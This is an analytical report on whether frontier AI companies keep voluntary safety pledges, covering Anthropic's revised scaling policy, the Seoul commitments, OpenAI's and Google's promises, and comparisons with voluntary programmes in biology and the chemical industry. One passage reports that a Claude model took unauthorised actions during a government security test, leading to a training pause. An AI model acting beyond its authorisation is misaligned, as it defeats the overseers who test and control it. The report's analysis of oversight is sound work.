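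"Highly capable" here means, for now, that a model could double the pace of AI progress. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic's leaders describe the industry roughly this way, so the company has not promised to delay in the situation it considers most likely.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates, and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally. It described the goals as "not hard commitments". It kept its existing level 3 protections in place.

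#### The case for the revision

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative but they became more positive after studying the details. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the promise's exception when the time came, which would give it an incentive to argue that the extra risk from its own models was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They think the last option is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

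Another argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty about risk. If Anthropic announced that a model had reached a threshold, it might have had to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards, so it had a reason to find that the model had not. On 10 February 2026, while that policy was still in force, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept a higher one. In November, the company announced that it had reached the higher threshold, which no longer required a pause. This is what would be expected if the argument were right, though Anthropic's models had also improved in the meantime.

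#### The case against it

Williams and Freund also give reasons for concern. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. Because a pause requires sacrifice, it would have been a credible signal of danger that might have pushed governments to act. A report that admits high risk and then defends going ahead will attract less attention. Other companies had modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's and could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. And if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

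They add that Anthropic could have promised more without being the only company to slow down. For example, it could have committed a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or required board approval to release any model above a certain capability. Under the new policy, the company still sets most of its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

The old promise might also have required action within the year. Anthropic had previously used a doubling of the pace of AI progress to define its highest threshold for automated research, which it says it reached in November. Under version 2.2, a model at that threshold would have needed security strong enough to resist theft by governments. Without it, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its exception. The comparison is rough, because the November decision rested partly on models that Anthropic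 expected to build, while the old rule applied to models it had.

Soon afterwards Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, which is close to what the old promise might have required. But under the old policy the safeguards had to meet a standard before training could resume, and now Anthropic only has to be satisfied with its progress.

#### Broken promise or revised policy?

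Anthropic did not breach the text of its policy, but anyone who trusted the company because of its original promise to pause lost what they had relied on. The policy had always allowed the board to amend it, and by Anthropic's own assessments no model had yet required a pause. But a promise to pause is mainly useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and those reasons are strongest when rivals are close behind and less careful. Anthropic foresaw careless rivals in 2023 and told the public that they would be no excuse, yet in 2026 it gave them as its reason for withdrawing the promise.

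In Anthropic's defense, the 2023 footnote was about how to measure the risk from a model, while the 2026 argument was about whether a pause by one company would make the world safer. Anthropic could have sincerely changed its mind about the second question. That would make the revision more honest, but the next unilateral promise would be no more reliable, because the company's leaders could change their minds again.

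### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as companies from Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks had to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how the company would keep its models below them.

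Most of the leading American companies met the deadline. Others, including the French company Mistral AI, were late. xAI published a draft and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took about six. By March 2026, twelve companies had such frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to have one.

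The signatories also promised to be open about how they were applying their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking that promise. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a safety report only weeks later. The company said it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting after a release, so each side had some basis for its position.

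In their strongest Seoul commitment, which has received less attention, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic signed this promise less than two years before it decided that it could not commit to pausing alone, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. Its best defence is that the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company can comply by changing what it counts as intolerable, but on that reading the promise loses most of its meaning.

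### OpenAI's charter and its promise of computing power

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said the promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

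It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept this promise. It is still competing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it never named anyone who could decide whether a rival had met the conditions. Some forecasters now expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027, so the timing in OpenAI's example no longer looks remote. OpenAI could still say that no rival is close enough or sufficiently aligned with its values, and it has an obvious interest in saying so because it would be judging a competitor.

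OpenAI's promise of computing power was easier to test. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than humans, and said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

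OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept the pledge. It moved the team's work to other groups, and the four years do not end until July 2027, so it could argue that it still has time. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5 per cent of the total three years later. On the available evidence, OpenAI fell far short of the pledge while the team existed, which is a bad sign given that the pledge was shrinking relative to the company's total computing power.

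### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google also said it would not renew the drone contract.

The pledge seems to have cost Google potential revenue. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also said parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications, so it might have lost the bid anyway.

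Google removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, said there was a global competition to lead in AI and that democracies should lead it. A year later, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. The weapons pledge limited how customers could use Google's AI, not how fast Google developed it. It is still a useful comparison because, like a promise to pause, it meant turning down business that a rival could take. Google's pledge lasted more than six years, much longer than Anthropic's.

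### Which promises have lasted

The cases fall into promises to publish something, to test models, to spend resources and to hold back.

| Type | Promise | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | White House: report on models (2023) | Mostly kept: average score of 64 per cent |
| Publish | Seoul: publish a safety framework (2024) | Kept by most leading companies, sometimes late |
| Publish | Anthropic: report on the risk of sabotage by its new frontier models (2025) | Kept for Claude Opus 4.6 |
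| Test | White House: red-team models (2023) | Public evidence from most leading companies, but not from many others |
| Test | Anthropic: test at fixed intervals (2023) | Slightly late once; Anthropic then doubled the interval |
| Test | Anthropic: build a better internal red-teaming method by January 2027 | Completed in October 2026, by its own assessment |
| Spend | OpenAI: a fifth of its 2023 computing power for safety research | Apparently not kept while the team existed |
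| Hold back | Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Kept for more than six years, then withdrawn |
| Hold back | OpenAI: stop competing with a safer rival (2018) | Untested |
| Hold back | Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag (2023) | Withdrawn after 29 months |
| Hold back | Seoul: do not develop a model with intolerable risks (2024) | No signatory has said that it applies |

Promises to publish have lasted best, followed by promises to test. One likely reason is that tighter competition does not make them much harder to keep. A safety report takes about the same work whether the nearest rival is a year or a week behind, but a three-month pause could lose a company its lead over a rival that is a week behind. Companies can also publish or test badly and still keep their promise, which is harder with a promise to stop.

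The roadmap goal in the table shows both the strength and the weakness of these promises. Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method that would find ways around its filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February the company had only "moderate confidence" of reaching this goal. Anthropic finished almost three months early and published its reasons for thinking it had succeeded, but it had chosen the goal, run the comparison and judged the result itself.

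Going by this record, Anthropic's September 2026 promise to admit embedded evaluators is more likely to last than its promise to wait 14 days. Giving outsiders access resembles a promise to publish or test, while the wait requires the company to hold back, and it will mean giving up more progress as AI speeds up research.

Companies have sometimes paused training without having promised to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. Two incidents led to the pause, and in one of them Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had dropped its promise only months earlier, and Williams and Freund had written that they already thought it unlikely the company would ever pause. OpenAI paused some of its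 training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Neither company had said in advance what would make it stop, or for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

#### How much weight the record can bear

Of the four promises to hold back in the table, companies withdrew two, and the other two have not clearly been tested. Even if companies kept 78 per cent of such promises, two unrelated promises would both fail about one time in twenty. Google and Anthropic also both cited competition, so the two withdrawals amount to less than two independent pieces of evidence. This record gives an outsider reason to doubt that a promise to hold back will survive heavy competition, but it is not enough to estimate how often one will.

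Failures are also easier to notice, because a withdrawn pledge makes headlines and a safety test finished on schedule does not. A list of famous cases will therefore overrepresent failures. Companies that disclose their own failures can look worse for the same reason. The public knows that Anthropic was three days late with its tests in 2024 because Anthropic said so. A company that published no testing schedule could have been months late without anyone finding out.

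## How voluntary pledges have fared in other industries

AI companies have made too few promises to hold back for anyone to calculate how often they keep them. Other industries have longer records. Biologists, chemical manufacturers and technology companies have all promised restraint or improvement that no law required at the time, and economists have compared some of the companies that made promises with others that didn't. These records give outsiders a base rate (how often people have kept promises of a given kind) to start from before they look at a particular company.

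How often companies keep voluntary pledges depends heavily on which cases are counted. A promise to recycle office paper is a poor guide to a promise to delay a product worth billions, so the cost of complying is the first thing to compare. A few competitors can also monitor one another more easily than a thousand can. Companies have more reason to keep a promise if someone would notice them breaking it, or if a government is ready to impose something worse.

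An outsider also has to decide what counts as success. Most published success rates measure only whether companies reached their targets. Results are usually worse in studies that measure what the promise changed.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. Both used recombinant DNA, then a new method of joining genes from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not have naturally. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Several of the eleven worked in this field themselves, and Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey virus.

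The letter also called for an international meeting early the following year, so laboratories knew roughly when the pause would be reconsidered. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to end the general pause after about seven months and resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. They also agreed to keep putting off the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines, which the laboratories it funded had to follow.

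Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this claim rests largely on the word of people in the field, though a biologist who broke the pause could not have published the experiment without admitting it. Researchers also gave up fairly little, since they could continue other experiments and hardly anyone in 1974 was selling products made with the method.

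In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later, from the journal *Science*. By 1977 the rules were binding on NIH-funded laboratories, and the potential rewards were much larger than they had been during the pause.

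### The halts on selling facial recognition to police

In June 2020, during the protests over a police officer's murder of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days of one another, but the terms of those limits differed considerably.

| Company | What it promised | Until when | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition software | No end date | In 2023 reporters revealed a contract worth about £55 million for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching |
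| Amazon | To stop police from using its Rekognition face-matching service | One year | Amazon extended the halt indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | Not to sell the technology to US police departments | Until a national law grounded in human rights regulates it | Congress passed no such law in the years that followed, and in 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of an AI service |

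IBM said that the British system was not general-purpose software and that the contract was consistent with its promise. Whether that is right depends on how the words "general purpose" in the promise are read. Amazon and Microsoft still had their restrictions in place in 2024, four years after announcing them. Amazon's halt covers only face matching in criminal investigations, and its terms make an exception for finding missing people. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition software. It described a project to search images and video for items such as weapons, which the halt does not cover.

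The companies mostly kept their word, but they had not given up much. Microsoft said at the time that it did not sell facial recognition to US police departments, and IBM was leaving a market in which it was a minor supplier. Police forces could also buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which had made no such promise. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive said that US police had run almost a million searches with its product. The three halts may have encouraged cities and legislators to act, but they probably did not greatly reduce police use of facial recognition.

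### How gene-synthesis companies screen orders

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Someone could order parts of a dangerous virus, so in 2009 five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check every order. Members compare the requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and confirm that the customer has a legitimate reason for wanting it. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

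The remaining suppliers do not have to check anything, so a buyer with bad intentions would look for them. Early screening also ignored short pieces of DNA, which a skilled person can join together, and laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make DNA. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, far more than the coverage figure would suggest. High participation shows that companies have adopted a procedure, but test orders are needed to find out whether it works.

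Screening costs money every year, because specialists must examine suspicious orders while the customer waits. A supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster, and as the price of DNA falls, screening makes up a larger share of a supplier's costs. Governments have therefore moved slowly towards requiring it. The United States published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025, around the time the rule was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise it. The European Commission proposed a legal duty in December 2025. Sixteen years after the industry's first agreement, the largest suppliers were still screening voluntarily, and the gaps that need a law to close them were still open.

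### The 33/50 programme and its headline result

The three cases above have no proper comparison group. Nobody knows how many laboratories would have done the forbidden experiments in 1974, or how much face-matching software Amazon would have sold, without the pledges. The 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in February 1991, is much easier to study, because American factories had to report their toxic releases every year whether they joined or not.

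The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, such as benzene, lead and mercury. The national goals were to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. Companies set their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them or for staying out. In its final record of the programme, EPA (1999) reported that the country had reached the 50 per cent goal a year early. By 1995 releases had fallen by 55 per cent.

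Companies also seem to have kept their promises, though measuring from 1988 made this easier. Of the 1,294 that joined, 779 set a target that the agency could measure against that year, and 593 of those, or 76 per cent, met it. By the end of 1990, before the programme existed, the companies that went on to meet their pledges had already cut 149 million pounds, or 47 per cent of everything they pledged.

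GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a review by Congress's auditors, found the same problem in the first results. About 40 per cent of the reductions up to 1992 had come before the launch, and about 26 per cent came from companies that never joined. Those shares may overlap, so participants' cuts after the launch made up between 34 and 60 per cent of the total. The programme achieved at most that share, since participants might have made some of those cuts without it.

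#### Four comparisons and a fifth

The apparent effect of the programme depends on what one compares. The table uses the agency's own figures.

| Comparison | Fall among participants or targeted chemicals | Fall in the comparison group | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: all releases, 1988 to 1995 | 55% | None | 55 points |
| Participants and non-participants, 1988 to 1995 | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
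| Participants and non-participants, 1990 to 1995 | 55% | 36% | 19 points |
| Targeted chemicals and other reported chemicals, 1990 to 1995 | 47% | 25% | 22 points |

Adding a comparison group removes more than half of the headline effect. The last row is also weaker evidence for the programme than it seems. The two groups of chemicals had fallen at almost the same rate before 1991, which makes them look comparable, but an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was forcing companies to phase out some of the targeted chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. One of these, a solvent called 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell by 88 per cent.

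The table also ignores the fact that participants were already improving faster. Between 1988 and 1990 their releases fell by about 10.8 per cent a year, and non-participants' by 3.6 per cent. During the programme the yearly falls were 14.6 and 8.5 per cent. Economists allow for such a head start by comparing how much each group changed, a method they call difference-in-differences:

(14.6 − 10.8) − (8.5 − 3.6) = 3.8 − 4.9 = −1.1 percentage points a year

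Both groups sped up, and the companies that had not joined sped up slightly more, so this comparison gives no reason to credit the programme. The calculation is crude because it has only two years of earlier data and large polluters dominate the totals. Still, it shows how a gap of 24 points can disappear even when everyone accepts the figures.

#### What later studies found

Researchers with data on individual companies also disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, concluded that public recognition and the chance to avoid costs under mandatory rules gave chemical companies strong reasons to join. They also found that participants cut toxic releases by more than non-participants did, according to the literature review by Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary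 pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at 19 industry groups and attributed the fall in releases to a trend unrelated to the programme.

In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), Vidovic and Khanna then narrowed the comparison to 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined the programme. They compared the factories that made their own commitment with those that didn't. A parent received public recognition even if only one of its factories took part, so the others could share the credit without doing anything. The factories that committed did no better than the rest. This comparison could have hidden an effect of the programme, because a parent that took its promise seriously might also have pressed its uncommitted factories to improve.

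By contrast, Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that releases fell significantly faster at participating factories, although the effect was weaker when they used data on whole companies. The program probably reduced releases in some places, but by far less than the 55 per cent fall suggests.

### Responsible Care and the problem of selection

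Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members differ from non-members before the programme has any effect. Because of this problem, called selection, a programme will look better than it is if companies that were already improving join for the free publicity, and worse if companies in trouble join for protection.

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied example. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, and the public did not distinguish much between chemical companies. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

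The codes required companies to set up certain practices but didn't set targets for the results. Members had to work towards "ongoing reduction" of their waste, for example, but each could decide how much to cut and how. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, which expelled no members for falling short in the programme's first decade. One of the association's own board members said the programme lacked tough enforcement.

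King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with non-members, using data from 3,606 factories between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and estimated how much each factory should emit for its size and type of product. Companies whose factories emitted more than estimated were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the calculations they improved more slowly.

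Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1989, members kept improving at about their old pace while non-members sped up. A member could still have truthfully reported a large fall, and a reader without a comparison group would have credited the programme for it.

#### Correcting for who joined

King and Lenox were cautious about the finding that members did worse. When they compared each company with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during the period, so that comparison rested on few cases.

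Gamper-Rabindran and Finger approached the problem differently. They looked to a company's other factories for something that made the company more likely to join but did not affect pollution at the factory under study. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of political pressure on a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so that plant's later record is better evidence of what membership does. The method fails if improvements at one plant make it cheaper to improve the others. The researchers tested for this but could not rule it out entirely.

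In the raw figures from an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and by only 2.6 per cent at others. Members' advantage disappeared after the researchers allowed for differences between plants and for the decision to join. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. An increase of that size would cancel about four years of the industry's normal progress.

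King and Lenox suggest that joining could make a company dirtier because membership works like insurance. It makes companies look alike to outsiders, so a poor performer faces less pressure and can do less to cut pollution. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has observed managers reasoning this way.

Responsible Care did better on safety than on pollution. Between 1988 and 2001 it seems to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, depending on the correction for selection. Perhaps companies took the safety codes more seriously because an explosion destroys their own property, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

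#### Did outside auditors help?

Critics blamed the poor results on the lack of outside checks, and from 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents.

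These results count against the view that audits make voluntary promises work. The most likely reason is that the codes never set a level of emissions. An auditor could confirm that a company had a waste-reduction plan, a manager responsible for it and regular reviews, even if the company emitted as much as before. The industry's own reporting has not solved the problem of comparison either. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) lists a 45 per cent fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2 per cent rise in hazardous air pollutants, while the number of facilities reporting such pollutants rose 14 per cent. Without figures for similar companies outside the association, neither number shows what membership achieved.

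### When non-members change too

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because a voluntary programme sometimes affects non-members too. In 2007 Ohio's government, embarrassed by the state's high position in the national pollution rankings, invited 100 of the state's largest polluters to join a programme called Tox-Minus. Forty-four accepted, and nine other facilities joined without a formal invitation. Members set their own five-year targets and received publicity and technical help.

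Griffiths and colleagues matched each member with non-members that had looked equally likely to join, then compared how their emissions changed. Being invited led to a significant fall in a facility's air emissions, whether or not it joined. But members did better on the pollutants that the federal Clean Air Act already covered. Companies may have taken the regulator's invitation as a sign that they were being watched, or that compulsory limits would follow if the voluntary programme failed.

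A study that compared only members with invitees who declined would have missed most of this effect. The same may be true of 33/50, whose organisers invited thousands of companies, and of Responsible Care, since non-members began improving faster just after it started. If a study finds no difference between members and non-members, the promise itself was not what changed companies' behaviour, but the programme may still have changed it in both groups.

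Ohio's programme also shows that enthusiasm can fade quickly. All 53 members submitted a progress report for the first year, but only 42 did for the second.

### Voluntary programmes as a group

Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and famous cases are not typical. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited a book of case studies of environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, and summarised the results in the magazine Resources (2007). Estimated effects ranged from zero to 28 per cent, with the highest figure coming from the more favourable reading of 33/50's results. The energy and climate programmes all cut emissions by less than 10 per cent, and more often by about 5 per cent, compared with what would have happened without them.

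Strong incentives increased the total effect of voluntary programmes mainly by persuading more companies to join. Denmark, for example, refunded almost all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an efficiency agreement, and made them repay the refund if they broke the agreement. Companies in programmes like this made only slightly larger cuts than companies in programmes with weak incentives. Morgenstern and Pizer found it hard to recommend voluntary programmes "where there is a clear desire for major changes in behavior".

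The American programmes that Griffiths and colleagues review are no more encouraging. Members of Climate Wise, a federal programme on greenhouse gases, improved at first, but the gain disappeared within one or two years. Ski resorts that joined the Sustainable Slopes programme did no better than others over its first five years. Companies that reported reductions to a voluntary federal register of greenhouse gases increased their emissions, while those that stayed out cut theirs. A programme for metal finishers did better in its later years than in its early ones, but the threat of regulation helped to explain the reductions by both members and non-members.

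Companies that make a new pledge will therefore probably meet a target they chose themselves, as about three-quarters did in 33/50, but the pledge will probably change their conduct by a few per cent, and sometimes not at all. Neither of these starting estimates comes from promises to stop doing something profitable, for which there is no comparable set of studies.

### Conditions that went with pledges that held

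| Case | Cost of keeping it | Competitors | Could outsiders see a breach? | Threat of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA pause | Low: months of delay to some experiments | A small group of laboratories | Partly, since results had to be published | Strong, through research funding | Apparently kept for seven months, then replaced by rules |
| Facial recognition halts | Low for these three companies | Several, which kept selling | Partly, through public contracts | Moderate: city bans and bills in Congress | Mostly kept, but police could buy elsewhere |
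| Gene-synthesis screening | Moderate, and it recurs | Many, in several countries | Only by placing test orders | Weak at first, then growing | Most large suppliers screen, with serious gaps |
| 33/50 | Chosen by each company | Thousands of companies | Yes, through compulsory yearly reports | Strong for some chemicals | Most measurable targets met; effect disputed |
| Responsible Care | Chosen by each company | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 were members | Emissions yes, management practices no | Moderate | No faster fall in pollution; fewer accidents |

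The pledges that were kept required little sacrifice. No company in the five cases gave up a large and growing business for years because it had pledged to. The DNA pause came closest to a real sacrifice, but it was short, had a meeting planned from the start and ended in rules backed by the main funder.

The second pattern is that the programmes with better results had a credible outside power behind them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American electricity companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its inspectors visited every plant, and twice it passed a critical assessment to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, considered it highly successful and called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".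 The industry was also small, and regulation protected its companies from much of the competition that tempts companies in other industries to cheat.

King later listed similar conditions in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* Successful programmes tend to have pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, an impartial check on compliance, and a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care's results after 2005 suggest that an impartial check is not enough without such pressure, or without a measurable target.

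### Where AI differs

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power, one of the more hopeful cases, in that a joint promise would have few members to organise. But nuclear operators rarely took customers from one another, and AI companies do so constantly. AI companies also give up more by pausing as research speeds up, whereas a factory that has installed cleaner equipment has usually paid most of the cost already.

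The public record on AI is also much thinner. Researchers could test 33/50 and Responsible Care because a law already required every large factory to report its releases, whether or not it had made a pledge. No equivalent data show how fast each AI company is developing new capabilities, so nobody could repeat these studies for AI today. If a company announced that it had slowed down by a tenth, outsiders would have no data on its earlier pace or on similar companies to compare it with.

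Partial success is also worth less in AI than in the chemical industry. If half the chemical industry cuts its emissions, people breathe cleaner air whatever the other half does. A slowdown by half the frontier AI companies may delay a dangerous capability only slightly, because the others can still develop it. The facial recognition halts are a closer parallel, because the buyers went to other suppliers.

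Of the AI promises made in 2026, the White House Accord looks most like Responsible Care, because it calls for controls and audits but doesn't specify what they must achieve. The chemical industry's record suggests that the signatories will comply but that the Accord by itself won't change much. Anthropic's training delay is more like the DNA pause, because it stops a particular activity for a few months while people work on making it safer. But the biologists had arranged to explain themselves to their peers before they resumed, and the body that funded their research then wrote the rules. Anthropic has arranged neither a similar explanation to its peers nor outside rules, although Amodei's proposals to lawmakers would provide such rules.

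## How to check what a company is doing

No law makes an AI company publish how fast its models are improving, so outsiders must infer this from things the company does for other reasons, such as launching products, renting chips or advertising jobs. A slowdown would affect all of these, but so would many other events, and most of the signs would appear months late.

### What an outsider can watch

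| Sign | What a slowdown would look like | How late it appears | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Longer gaps, or smaller improvements | Months after the training | Unfinished misuse filters, a failed training run, too few chips to serve customers |
| Computing contracts | Fewer or shorter new contracts | A year or more, since companies sign long before the chips arrive | Expensive credit, cheaper chips, weak demand |
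| Spending in filings | Research spending grows more slowly than revenue | One to three months after the period ends | Lower chip prices, a change in accounting |
| Hiring | Fewer openings in capability research, more in safety | Days for advertisements, months for the staff | Cost cutting, or AI doing the work |
| Safety reports | Longer testing, models held back, recorded delays | Weeks to months | New legal duties, more thorough reporting |
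| Policy edits | New or tighter limits | None, if someone compares versions daily | Legal advice, clearer drafting |
| Lobbying | Support for rules that bind the company itself | Up to four months | Hope that the rules will hurt rivals more |
| Departures | Capability researchers leave for faster companies | Days | Pay, exhaustion, a quarrel |
| Leaks | Staff describe cancelled or postponed training | Unpredictable | A grievance, or a story the company wanted out |

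These signs are more useful for exposing false claims than for confirming true ones. If a company said in November that it had paused pretraining and then released a model from a new generation in January, there would be reason to doubt the claim. If it released nothing until June, the delay could be due to a pause or to a training run that went wrong.

Hiring has become especially hard to interpret. A company that advertises fewer research jobs may be slowing down, or its models may be doing work it used to hire people for, in which case it may be speeding up. The kinds of jobs advertised are more useful than the total, but they don't show when the company moves staff internally.

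Financial filings are similarly limited because companies usually report research and development as a single figure, which does not separate work that makes models more capable from work that makes them safer. Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. Readers will be able to work out roughly how much the company spent on research in the quarter when it delayed its training run, but probably not what it spent the money on.

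In the United States, lobbyists must disclose every quarter which bills they worked on and how much they received, but not which side they were on. To find out whether a company supported a limit on the pace of AI development, an outsider therefore also needs its letters to legislators, its testimony and, if possible, the amendments it asked for.

Policy edits are the easiest sign to follow, because anyone can save a page and compare it with the next version. Zinner compared versions of Anthropic's S-1 and found the company's announcement that it had reached its threshold for automated research.

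Departures and leaks can reveal what is happening inside a company before it publishes anything. But they give a skewed picture, because satisfied employees rarely contact journalists and former employees who own shares have a reason to keep quiet. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to their managers, but it does not protect them for talking to the press.

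### Why the industry's speed is no guide to one company's restraint

If Anthropic slowed down, measures of overall AI progress might not change. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

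This trend follows whichever company is in front. If one company paused for six months while a close rival carried on, the rival's models would keep the line rising and hide the pause. The line could also flatten without any company slowing down, for instance because the tests had become too easy to tell the best models apart.

Comparing one company's models with the trend does not help much either. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that fell six weeks behind its earlier course would have models with a time horizon about a quarter shorter on any given date. METR's margins of error are wider than that. In 2025 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range from about one hour to nearly four and a half hours.

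A measurement from inside one company is more useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small AI news site, explains that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

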